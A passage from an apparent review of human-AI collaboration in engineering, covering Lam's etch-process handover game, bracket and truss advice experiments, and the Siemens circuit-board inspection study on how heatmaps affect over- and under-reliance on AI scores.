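Even with the engineer's early results and ranges, handing over at A was more likely to raise the cost than lower it. Point C was best for all three algorithms. Algo3's median cost there was $52,000, including the engineer's share, and Fried (2023), in *Chips Making Chips*, gives its success rate as 99%. Costs rose again after C, so a graph of cost against handover point is V-shaped.

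The V comes from adding two costs:

total cost = engineer's spending before handover + algorithm's spending after it

In an invented example, an engineer who hands over to the algorithm after spending $15,000 may leave it with so little data that it needs another $100,000. If the engineer hands over after spending $40,000 on good data, the algorithm may need only $12,000, for a total of $52,000. If the engineer carries on to $85,000, the algorithm might finish for $8,000, but the total is then $93,000, because the extra $45,000 of data saved only $4,000.

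Engineers add less near the end because they can no longer work out from general trends which small change to make. A change that corrects the width at the top may spoil the width at the bottom. According to Fried's slides, this fine-tuning can take up more than half of an engineer's development work. In a 2023 interview in Silicon Semiconductor, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik said that experience hardly seemed to matter at this stage, and that even senior engineers appeared to change settings almost at random.

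The researchers identified point C only afterwards, and its position depends on the engineer, the algorithm and the process. Kanarik told Semiconductor Engineering that handing over slightly before or after the best point still saves money (*Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab*). A company could hand over to the algorithm when an engineer's progress slows, which Gottscho (2024) calls the "Inflection of Frustration" in *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*. But in the game, the researchers did not test a rule that an engineer could apply during the work.

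Developing the process generally cost less when a more senior engineer handed over to the algorithm, although one junior engineer's data worked as well as the seniors'. Kanarik warned in Silicon Semiconductor that if the engineer can't find the right direction on a very hard process, the computer may not either.

### Recipes that come without reasons

In 95% of their recipes, the engineers changed only one or two settings, which made it easier to link a change in the hole to its cause. The algorithms changed many settings at once and gave no explanation. One of Gottscho's slides lists eleven recipes from an algorithm in which almost every number differs from one recipe to the next. Some of the algorithms' trials also looked like steps backwards, as recipe B might in the example above.

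Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to find such recipes hard to accept. They warn that engineers will have to resist intervening, even though the algorithm isn't guaranteed to succeed, because intervening could raise costs. An engineer who interrupted the algorithm to run three batches of four recipes would add $15,000 to the bill, and the results might not help.

The game did not measure whether engineers would do this, because the expert had no say after the handover. (A later experiment with bracket designs did measure how often people reject good advice.) The median of $52,000 therefore applies to cases where the engineer never steps in. Kanarik said in the interview that Lam's engineers were happy to give up fine-tuning because they find it frustrating, which is encouraging but is one manager's impression.

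An engineer can set safe ranges and a spending limit before handing over to the algorithm, then test the final recipe on several wafers. Approving only recipes that look promising would be a poor form of review here, because a recipe can miss the target and still be a useful trial.

Researchers can sometimes extract an explanation afterwards. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes rules drawn from a Bayesian optimisation of four settings for growing thin films. A person using these rules tuned the process by hand, one setting at a time, and after 58 runs nearly matched the algorithm's best result on a measure of film quality. Simple rules may be harder to find when 11 settings interact strongly.

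### What the simulation left out

The competition covered one process and nine people, and the $105,000 benchmark comes from one person. Lam also sells the simulation software it used to build the game. The researchers adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the general behaviour of real etching data, but in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, Gottscho describes the virtual process as "not precisely predictive". The savings may therefore be quite different on a real machine.

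Real wafers and machines also vary. The simulated results varied by only about 2 nm, whereas Kanarik said in the interview that a recipe from three years ago would probably give a different result today. *Bayesian optimization for stable properties amid processing fluctuations in sputter deposition* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in real coating experiments. The researchers thought that several factors might have changed the machine's operating voltage during a long gap between experiments. Such a change can mislead an algorithm that treats old and new results as equally relevant, but it can also mislead an engineer, so it isn't obvious which of them the game favoured by leaving this variation out.

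The algorithms also worked from the six measurements alone, while the engineers could see a picture of each hole.

### Results on real wafers

Lam began using the approach on real wafers soon after the competition. Kanarik reported "good results" in 2023 without giving figures, and Lam Research (2024) described the cost savings as meaningful. These statements show that the company found the method worth using, but they don't show how much money it saves.

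*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the equipment maker ASMPT and Radboud University that used a laser to cut finished wafers into separate chips. The process had 11 settings, as in Lam's game, and the cuts had to avoid cracks and chipping.

| How they found the settings | Wafers per hour | Met the quality limits |
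|---|---|---|
| Standard settings from a database | 3.70 | No |
| Standard settings, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | Yes |
| Best settings the algorithm tried during its search | 2.81 | Yes |
| Settings predicted to be best from all the data | 3.25 | Yes |
| Those predicted settings, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | Yes |
| Settings predicted to be best when speed mattered most | 3.34 | No |

The algorithm's predicted settings were 8% faster than the engineer's, and after one round of refinement by an engineer they were 34% faster. However, the refined settings may produce weaker chips. The chips' average strength on the back was 388 MPa, compared with 419 MPa for the engineer's original settings, but 15 tests of each were too few to tell whether the difference was real.

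Here the computer went first and the human last, the reverse of Lam's order. This probably worked partly because trials used little material. The search on these wafers took 174 iterations but only four wafers, whereas Lam's game charged for a new wafer with every recipe. Experts had also decided how much weight the algorithm should give speed, strength and the other goals, and its statistical model started with information from an earlier experiment on plain silicon. Leeftink and colleagues did not test Lam's order on the same wafers, so their results don't show which order is better.

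The search took about three weeks, within the two to four weeks an engineer would need. It therefore mainly saved skilled labour, because a technician could run the trials.

The final recommendation still needs a physical test. The settings chosen for speed were fast, as predicted, but 16% of the chips had cracked corners.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Kanarik and colleagues suggested that algorithms with built-in process knowledge could take over from engineers earlier. That knowledge could come from simulation. According to Gottscho's 2024 slides, running a real recipe costs $1,000 and takes half a day, while simulating one costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes. At those prices, 35,000 random recipes would cost about $3,850 to simulate and $35 million to run on wafers. Even a rough simulator could rule out many bad settings before anyone etched a wafer.

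Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, trained a small neural network on a software model of an etching process. The network then found a recipe that met the targets in five more trials. They compare this with at least 20 trials for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. But both of those figures come from the Lam competition, while the five trials ran in a different simulation built on generated data, so the comparison doesn't show that five real wafers would be enough.

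Their recipe would also give an engineer reason to question it, because it set one gas flow at 11.6, above the ranges that the senior engineers (0 to 5) and junior engineers (3 to 8) had searched. The engineers may have overlooked a good region, or the simulation may be wrong there. Etching a wafer with the recipe would help determine which.

Language models are another possible source of advice. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) uses one to adjust a simulator to match real measurements. It does this at the stage where Lam's algorithms struggled, before there is enough data for a reliable statistical model. The language model receives the simulator's current errors and some written rules about the process, then proposes changes with a short physical reason for each. This resembles the expert's role in Lam's strategy, but the system does not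 choose recipes for wafers, so a bad proposal wastes computing time rather than a wafer.

*VPEvolve* (2026) applies a language model to lithography, the step that prints a chip's pattern using light. The light distorts small shapes, so engineers write recipes that correct the mask in advance. The model edits the recipe using process manuals, tools for examining the layout and feedback from commercial correction software. Conventional optimisation can tune numbers an engineer has already chosen, but editing a recipe also involves writing new rules for particular shapes.

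In both systems, a language model supplies knowledge that the algorithms in the 2023 game lacked, and other software tests its proposals. Researchers could test whether a language model can replace Lam's expert by having the model play the same game up to point C, passing its results to Algo3 and comparing the total cost with $52,000.

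## Choosing between bracket designs with an adviser that is sometimes wrong

The user of an advisory tool can overrule it, unlike the engineer in Lam's game after the handover. With only two options, overruling the tool improves results only if most of the rejected recommendations are wrong. Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) measured how well people choose which recommendations to reject in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*. They had 90 participants choose between pairs of jet-engine brackets, with suggestions from a simulated AI model that was sometimes wrong.

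### The bracket choices

General Electric held a public contest to redesign a bracket that supports a jet engine during handling. A dataset of 381 designs from the contest lists each design's mass and maximum displacement, which is how far the bracket moves in a simulation of the worst load.

Thirty-three people weighed these two objectives against each other in the first experiment, in August 2021. Another 57 did so in the second, in November 2023, and also considered how long each bracket would take to 3D-print. Of the 90 participants, 82 were students and only 5 were working professionals, though all had taken at least one university course in mechanics.

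Each person made 30 choices. The screen showed the AI model's suggestion, 3D models of both brackets, pictures of how they deformed and graphs of the objectives. The instructions warned that the AI model might not always be right. The model suggested the better bracket in 15 choices and the worse one in 6. In the other 9, the brackets were equivalent and the suggestion was arbitrary. The model was right in 71% of the 21 choices where one bracket was better.

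The table gives the median participant's results. About half the people in the second experiment also saw an example meant to explain each suggestion.

| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed when one bracket was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Right suggestions followed | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 83% | 67% | 83% |
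| Better bracket chosen | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Arbitrary suggestions followed | 78% | 45% | 44% |

With two objectives, under-reliance was therefore 27% and over-reliance 17%. With three objectives and no examples, they were 24% and 33%.

### Did people use the advice too little?

Nandy and colleagues conclude that participants followed the adviser's suggestions too rarely. A person who always picked the better bracket would have followed 71% of them, but participants followed only 57% or 62%.

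But ordinary mistakes also push the rate below 71%. There were 15 right suggestions to reject by mistake and only 6 wrong ones to follow by mistake, so a person who makes both errors equally often will follow too few. Someone who never looked at the suggestions and picked the better bracket 76% of the time would agree with the model in:

0.71 × 0.76 + 0.29 × 0.24 = 0.61

That is 61% of the choices, close to what participants did. The low rate therefore can't show that they distrusted the model.

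Their accuracy is more informative. With two objectives, the median rates correspond to following 11 of the 15 right suggestions and rejecting 5 of the 6 wrong ones:

0.71 × 0.73 + 0.29 × 0.83 ≈ 0.76

This makes 16 good choices out of 21. Following every suggestion would have given 15. Participants lost four good choices by rejecting right suggestions and gained five by rejecting wrong ones. (Medians don't always combine this neatly, but the median accuracy was also 76%.)

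Nandy and colleagues note that participants left some good advice unused but still did slightly better than the model. Accepting every suggestion would therefore have made their results slightly worse. Telling participants to trust the model more would have helped only if they had accepted more of the right suggestions without accepting many more of the wrong ones.

The advantage over the model was just one choice in 21, and each person saw only six wrong suggestions. The difference between the 73% and 83% rates is also uncertain. It was statistically significant when the researchers compared participants' rates, but not in a second analysis that allowed for differences between bracket pairs.

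The experiments also can't show whether the advice helped, because no group worked without it. The suggestions were useful if the same people would have chosen correctly 65% of the time on their own, but harmful if they would have done so 80% of the time.

An adviser that is less accurate than the engineer can still be useful if the engineer knows when to consult it. Suppose an engineer is right on 89% of two-thirds of the choices and guesses on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 76%. If the engineer follows a 71% accurate model only when they would otherwise guess, overall accuracy rises to 83%. This assumes the model is as accurate on the choices the engineer finds hard as on the others, which the engineer should check.

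One of the most accurate participants in the first experiment compared weight and deflection first, and sometimes took the model's suggestion when neither bracket was clearly better.

Participants also estimated the model's reliability well. In the first experiment, their median estimate of how often it had suggested the better design was 70%, even though the only feedback they had received was their total score on four practice choices. But an engineer who knows that a tool is wrong about 30% of the time still doesn't know which suggestions to reject.

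### What made one bracket better

Nandy and colleagues built the answer key using non-dominated sorting. One bracket dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The method puts every bracket that no other bracket dominates into layer 1, then repeats the process on the remaining brackets to fill layer 2, and so on. Nandy and colleagues counted the bracket in the earlier layer as the better of each pair, and used only pairs at least four layers apart.

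This invented set of six brackets shows a weakness of the method.

| Bracket | Mass | Maximum displacement | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 g | 2.0 mm | 1 |
| B | 300 g | 0.6 mm | 1 |
| C | 350 g | 0.7 mm | 2 |
| D | 400 g | 0.8 mm | 3 |
| E | 450 g | 0.9 mm | 4 |
| F | 500 g | 1.0 mm | 5 |

Bracket A is in layer 1 because no other bracket is lighter. F is in layer 5 because B, C, D and E are all lighter and stiffer than F. The method ranks A four layers above F, although F moves only half as far. If the engine allows at most 1.2 mm of movement, F is usable and A is not, but an engineer who chose F over A would be marked wrong.

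Similarly, participants in the experiments often rejected a "right" suggestion when the suggested bracket was lighter but moved more under load. Several explained that they put strength first because the part was for an aircraft. Others looked at the pattern of stress, which was reasonable because displacement measures stiffness and the instructions also asked for strength. Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy sometimes reflected different priorities rather than poor judgement. Some of the four rejections in the calculation above were therefore probably sensible engineering decisions.

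The participant who compared weight and deflection first also asked for the missing deflection limit. With that limit, the best choice would be the lightest bracket that met it. A company can avoid much of this disagreement by giving the engineer and the tool the same limits before either chooses.

### When neither bracket was better

With two objectives, participants followed 78% of the arbitrary suggestions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With three, they followed about 45%, which was not significantly different from chance. Participants with two objectives may have used the suggestion to break ties, while those with three could use the extra objective instead. One participant, who scored 90% in the second experiment, said that when two of the values were similar, they used the third to decide.

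Another possible explanation is that people would have chosen some of the suggested brackets anyway. The 50% figure assumes an even split without advice, but there were only nine equivalent pairs, and the suggested bracket may have happened to look better in several of them. Showing half the participants the opposite suggestion would have tested this, and Nandy and colleagues list not doing so among the study's limitations.

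There is some evidence that the suggestions did affect people's choices. In the first experiment, most people chose the suggested bracket in equivalent pairs even when it moved more, despite preferring stiff brackets elsewhere. The effect was weaker but still present when the researchers loosened their definition of "equivalent". The three-objective result was less stable, since the rate of choosing the suggested bracket was above or below 50% depending on how much they loosened the definition.

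Following an arbitrary suggestion does no harm if the two designs really are equivalent. But they may differ in something the model leaves out, such as how easily a mechanic can reach the bolts.

### Examples as explanations

The examples in the second experiment made no detectable difference to how often people followed suggestions or chose the better bracket. Each example was another bracket from the same layer as the suggested design, but its shape, mass and displacement could be quite different. One participant complained that the examples had little in common with the parts. When asked whether the examples helped, 15 people said yes and 14 said no.

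This is weak evidence against explanations in general, because these explanations didn't identify anything an engineer could check. A different kind of explanation did help people inspecting circuit boards at Siemens. The suggested bracket's position on the screen may have mattered more than the explanations did. In the second experiment, showing it on the left roughly doubled the odds that people chose it.

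### How confidence changes after good and bad advice

*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) analyses an experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students improved trusses, the frameworks of bars used in bridges and roofs. For each of 30 problems, the experiment recorded the change a student would have chosen alone. The student then saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it had improved the truss's strength-to-weight ratio. For half the students, the AI was right 80% of the time on the first 20 problems and 20% of the time on the last 10. For the other half, it was right 20% of the time on the first 20 and 80% of the time on the last 10.

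The students earned 5 points for each good choice and lost 5 for each bad one. Without advice, they averaged a total of about −35 over the first 20 problems, which means they made 6 or 7 good choices. Always following the AI, which was 80% accurate, would have given 16 good choices. They therefore had much more to gain from accepting advice than the people choosing brackets, who were about as accurate as their model.

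Carnegie Mellon University's project summary, *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, reports that participants' confidence in the AI changed after it performed poorly but not after it performed well. According to Nandy and colleagues, confidence started high, fell quickly with the 20% accurate AI and stayed stable with the 80% accurate one.

The students' confidence in themselves fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved. The researchers made the change without telling the students, much as a vendor might replace the model inside a product. A company that retests an assistant after such a change should therefore also tell its engineers about the change.

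More competent students did not rely significantly less on either the good AI or the poor one (correlations of −0.03 and −0.04). Competence was linked to a higher final score only with the poor AI, which makes sense because even a weak student could do well by following the good one. With the poor AI, more self-confident students generally followed the advice less, and from the sixth problem onwards they also tended to score higher.

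Chong and colleagues also conclude that the students were overconfident. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students rated their own ability at between 0.39 and 0.49, while the paper reports their actual competence as 0.17 or 0.18. But Chong and colleagues seem to have converted the scores incorrectly. A score of −36 on a scale from −100 to 100 converts to 0.32, so the gap is much smaller than reported. Also, a student who answers "neutral" when asked how good they are at trusses isn't necessarily predicting that half their choices will be right.

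### Does the advice improve the design?

A drone experiment had the comparison group that the bracket study lacked. Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021), in *When faced with increasing complexity*, randomly assigned students to design drones with or without an AI assistant, and analysed the results of 37 who had it and 33 who didn't. The assistant suggested variations on the current design, each optimised for range, speed, payload or cost. The students had two 20-minute sessions to meet a series of increasingly difficult targets. The researchers scored each drone by:

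quality = range × speed × payload ÷ cost

The students with AI designed better drones for the first three groups of targets and submitted more distinct designs overall. The difference in quality was not statistically significant for the fourth group. Nobody met the fifth group of targets.

Song and colleagues' quality scores are weak evidence for their conclusion that the assistant helped less with highly complex targets. The standardised difference between the groups was 0.68 for the fourth set of targets, about the same as the 0.66 for the third. Few drones met the fourth set, so the test may have had too little data to confirm a benefit.

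The assistant may have worked well because its ideas were easy to test. It proposed designs much further from the current one than those students tried on their own. Students could simulate any drone to see its range, speed, payload and cost, so a bad suggestion wasted only a little time.

Results for teams are less encouraging. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave teams a deep-learning assistant and abruptly changed the design problem partway through. The assistant helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams throughout. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* attributes the harm to mental overload and misplaced confidence. Nandy and colleagues report that teams often stopped exploring their own designs once they began following the advice.

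A strong team has less to gain from average advice and still has to spend time assessing it. But the harm is not inevitable. A later large experiment, *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams*, found that teams with AI coordinated and communicated better, provided the AI had a suitable interface. A company testing an assistant should compare results separately for its stronger and weaker teams, because an overall average could hide a loss among the strongest.

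### Do experienced designers defer less?

A small study by Autodesk researchers found mixed evidence on whether experienced engineers are harder to mislead. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design*, Ataei, Matejka and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to design a gear train for a model wind turbine, meeting a set of requirements at the lowest cost. Two of them had designed gear trains and had more than ten years of industry experience with CAD.

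Each participant used two versions of the tool for ten minutes each. One generated many complete designs to compare. The other recommended the next gear or shaft and where to put it, ranking the options by the estimated probability that each would come next, given the requirements and the parts already in place. These probabilities don't show whether the gears can carry the load.

Some participants took the top recommendation each time. One said they knew little about gears and would trust the AI. But one of the two experienced designers (P2 in the paper) was also seen choosing the top pick. When the tool gave several positions the same probability, P2 didn't use experience to choose one and became frustrated that the tool didn't show which was best.

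P2 had also told the researchers, "I don't trust anyone to ever just make a decision for me." What engineers say about trusting a tool can therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. P2's behaviour also varied, and the designer once rejected a top recommendation because it would have made the design needlessly complex. Engineers may find it easier to apply experience to a familiar question, such as whether a gearbox has too many parts, than to a choice between positions on an unfamiliar screen.

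The other experienced designer, P1, noticed that the tool gave no load ratings for the gears, and so had "zero confidence" that the design could transmit the necessary torque. P1 also pointed out that the spacing between gears depends on manufacturing tolerances, which the tool didn't show.

Only three participants met all the requirements with the version that generated whole designs, and only one did with the version that recommended parts. Yet participants' average confidence in their designs was 3.5 out of 5 with the first version and 3.1 with the second.

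As a remedy, P2 suggested sketching a rough design before opening the tool, so that the designer would have something to compare with each recommendation. In the truss experiment, students likewise had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, though the researchers didn't test whether this improved their final choices.

Two studies in other fields suggest that experienced people defer to AI less, sometimes too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was appropriate. Novices followed the AI more than experienced tutors did, which raised their accuracy but also led them to accept more of its mistakes. The experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration in E-Textile Design* (2026), a few designers decided where to put sensors on clothing to track shoulder movement. A language model helped a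 novice reach a layout similar to an experienced designer's best, but its suggestions may have hindered another designer with established ideas.

None of these studies included enough experienced engineers to measure the effect of experience in mechanical design. The bracket study had five working professionals, and the gear study had two long-serving gear designers. In the bracket experiments, participants' ratings of their own knowledge of mechanics were not clearly linked to accuracy.

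### Language models and practising professionals

Comparable experiments with practising mechanical or manufacturing engineers and language models are hard to find. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies of reliance on AI use novices. The advice in the bracket, truss and drone experiments was also just a design or a design change, whereas a language model can give reasons for its recommendation and respond to objections.

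The closest parallel study of working professionals comes from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% without a language model to 82.6% with one. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right, and those who had been right kept their answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong.

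Citations made the physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one. They resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. ARKNESS took a drilling speed from its documents without the steel's hardness, and that speed could mislead an engineer in the same way.

People may also defer to a language model before they know whether its advice is good. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants, who were not engineers, relied on the model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial. In the final trials without feedback, when people started with low confidence, the advice changed their answers 89% of the time, compared with 44% when they started with high confidence. Reliance fell to about chance level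 only when people were very confident and received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. Shops often can't provide feedback that quickly, since a poorly chosen alloy may take months to fail.

Software engineers seem to check much of what language models give them. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026), participants regularly scrutinised the model's designs, and one remarked that "you cannot just trust what it generates". *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) also found that software engineers generally verified the output, but they increasingly consulted the models before turning to documentation, colleagues or their own experience. An engineer who consults the model first may check its recommendation carefully without thinking of a better alternative.

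*Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, a 2026 case study by Gass, describes using an AI tool to help choose the wiring and circuit breakers for a home heat pump. The first recommendations looked normal, but the tool sometimes suggested a single-pole breaker for 240-volt equipment, which needs a two-pole breaker to disconnect both live wires. It also did not reliably keep to the maximum breaker size on the manufacturer's label. The designer found these problems by comparing the advice with the electrical code and the label.

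## Inspecting circuit boards at Siemens with and without explanations

A circuit board inspector can check an AI tool's advice in seconds if a picture of a good board is beside the one being judged. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on this kind of inspection in a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland.

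### The experiment

In the summer of 2021, 48 workers each had 35 minutes to approve or reject the same 200 circuit boards from photographs, or about ten seconds per board. Together they made 9,600 decisions. They were production staff, quality engineers and team leaders, with almost 14 years' experience on average. 172 of the boards were good and 28 had a defect, such as a missing component or one fitted the wrong way round.

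Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100 produced by an AI tool. In the instructions, workers learned that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the tool could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. The researchers randomly assigned 22 workers to see only the score. The other 26 also saw a heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph in which bright areas mark suspected defects.

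The tool measured how similar each photograph was to photographs of good boards. It didn't need a list of possible defects, so it could flag kinds that had never occurred before. The score summarised the whole photograph, and the heatmap showed where it differed from the good boards. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference in their results came from how they used the tool.

### Balanced accuracy

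A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time (172 out of 200) without finding a single defect. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (good boards approved ÷ all good boards + defective boards rejected ÷ all defective boards)

The worker who approves everything scores ½ × (172/172 + 0/28), or 50%. For the tool alone, the researchers counted any score below 90 as a rejection. A preprint with almost the same title, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), gives the counts. The tool approved 169 of the 172 good boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones:

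½ × (169/172 + 26/28) = 95.6%

Missing one more defect would lower this by 1.8 percentage points, and rejecting one more good board would lower it by only 0.3.

### How workers used the scores

The table compares the two groups to the tool working alone. The share of good boards each group approved can be calculated from the two figures above it.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Tool alone |
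|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards approved | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Right scores overridden (under-reliance) | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Wrong scores followed (over-reliance) | 13.6% | 3.1% | – |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). They did not slow workers down; both groups typically took about five seconds per board.

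Workers who saw only the score would have done better by following it every time. The tool was wrong about 5 of the 200 boards. On average, these workers corrected about four of the five mistakes but also overrode about 13 right scores. Workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all five and overrode about three right scores. (The paper describes the first group as "3.6 times more likely" to override a right score. The percentages show that they did so 4.6 times as often.)

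With heatmaps, 19 of the 26 workers had a higher balanced accuracy than the tool alone, but the group's average was only 0.7 points higher. As a group, the workers found almost exactly the same share of defects as the tool but rejected fewer good boards, which is why their average was higher.

Most of the defects that workers missed were on boards the tool had flagged. The published percentages imply that the score-only group approved 111 defective boards but followed a wrong score only 15 times, so at least 96 of those boards had a score below 90. In the heatmap group, at least 47 of 51 did. A factory could catch many of these defects by having a second inspector check any flagged board that the first one approves. For the score-only group, that would have meant at most about eight extra checks per 200 boards.

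The evidence on over-reliance is more limited than that on under-reliance because it comes from only five boards. The score-only group followed a wrong score 15 times out of 110, and the heatmap group did so 4 times out of 130. The difference was statistically significant across workers, but five other mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

A questionnaire would have revealed little of this, since the two groups gave average ratings of 4.9 and 5.0 out of 7 when asked whether they could trust the tool.

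### Why showing the location may help

The heatmaps improved people's decisions, whereas the example brackets in the earlier design experiment had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that workers can quickly check what a heatmap marks. If it marks a connector, the worker can compare that connector with the one in the reference photograph. The board is defective if the connector is missing, but the alarm was false if the mark is only a speck of dust. With only a score of 80, the worker has to search the whole board in a few seconds and, after finding nothing, may decide that the tool is wrong.

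This account is an inference, because nobody tested both kinds of explanation on the same task. The people and the decisions also differed. The Siemens workers knew these products well, and each board was either sound or defective. Most of the people choosing brackets were students, and they had to weigh one objective against another.

A second experiment by Senoner and colleagues is consistent with the inference. They asked 113 radiologists to use a different AI tool to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the tool's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% without, but they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% without. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that explanations help experts overrule wrong advice, which fits the factory result but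 not this one.

The radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare with the marked area. That may have made a false mark harder to dismiss than one on a circuit board.

A DFM tool would give an engineer the equivalent of a useful heatmap if it highlighted a pocket and displayed its measured depth beside the limit. The engineer could then check both numbers against the drawing. If the tool instead showed a picture of another part with a similar problem, the engineer would still have to do most of that work.

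### When the mark is in the wrong place

A mark can also stop people from searching the rest of the picture. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld tested this in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), using pictures of chocolate moulds that each held 81 bars. They ran two experiments with 30 people each, and simulated the AI to control its mistakes. Participants always saw the AI's verdict, and in half of each experiment they also saw a red box around the supposed fault.

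The second experiment used only faults that were hard to see. A box in the right place reduced errors from 32.7% to 1.9%. When the AI correctly reported a fault but the box marked an intact bar, errors rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% when there was no box. Many seem to have checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong and approved the mould without searching the rest thoroughly.

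False alarms did much less harm. When the mould had no fault, people with a box decided about a second faster than those without one and made no more errors. Checking only the marked spot is enough in that case, because there is no fault elsewhere to miss.

Overall, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct boxes were far more common than misplaced ones. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and had at most five seconds per picture, so trained inspectors might search more thoroughly. A company testing inspection software should still measure how often it marks the actual fault, separately from how often its verdict is right. A DFM tool needs the same check, because if it correctly reports an undersized radius but highlights the wrong pocket, the engineer may clear the part after checking only that pocket.

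### Limits of the Siemens result

All the factory workers had the AI score, so the experiment can't show whether they did better with the tool than without it. Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with 430 people who were not inspectors, and this time included a group without AI. Average balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. The score helped these novices, though they would have done even better by following it every time. Experienced workers probably have less to gain, because they know what the boards should look like.

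The factory sample was also small. Fifty-six workers took part, and the researchers excluded eight under rules set in advance. Six of the eight had run out of time, five of them in the score-only group. The exclusions don't seem to explain the result, because including all 56 workers gave a similar gain of 8.1 points. Siemens also funded one of the researchers, although the preprint states that the funders had no control over the study.

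Of the boards, 14% were defective, a higher share than the workers would normally see. The next table applies the measured rates to 10,000 boards of which 1% are defective.

| | Defects found (of 100) | Good boards rejected (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82 | About 475 |
| Tool alone | 93 | About 173 |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93 | About 40 |

At this defect rate, the heatmap's largest benefit is that the factory throws away far fewer good boards. The real numbers would probably differ, because people tend to miss more defects when defects are rare.

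The biggest limit in applying this experiment to engineers is that their task is different. An inspector compares a finished board with a picture of a correct one, but an engineer reviewing a process plan or a tolerance usually has no such picture, and several answers may be acceptable. Engineers also have more than ten seconds, so they can calculate or look something up. The experiment supports giving reviewers a specific thing to check, but its percentages can't be used to predict how often engineers would accept a wrong tolerance.

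### Other studies of overriding advice in factories

Later factory experiments on when people override AI advice are hard to find, especially for process settings. An earlier paper, *Case Study on Operator Compliance to Scheduling Decisions in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2018), examines whether operators at a chipmaker followed software that decided which job to run next. It concludes that compliance strongly affects a factory's performance, which could help explain why scheduling software does better in theory than in practice. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2023), the Siemens researchers describe giving explanation tools to process experts in a semiconductor factory. That project was about understanding a complex production process, not whether people reject the right recommendations.

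Process settings are harder to study than circuit boards because the right answer is often unknown. If an operator lowers the temperature a tool recommends and the parts come out well, nobody learns whether the recommended temperature would have worked better. Researchers would have to run both settings on comparable parts to find out.

The effort of overriding a tool may also affect how often people accept its mistakes. At Siemens, approving and rejecting a board each took one click. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment, not set in a factory, in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Requiring them to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Requiring operators to justify every changed setting in writing could therefore increase over-reliance. A factory could instead let them choose a reason from a short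 list and have an engineer follow up later.

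## When a wrong figure is accepted: an offshore platform and a printed aircraft part

A Siemens worker who followed one of the AI tool's wrong scores misjudged one circuit board, but an engineer who copies a wrong figure onto a drawing can put the error into every part the shop makes from it.

### Documented cases involving AI

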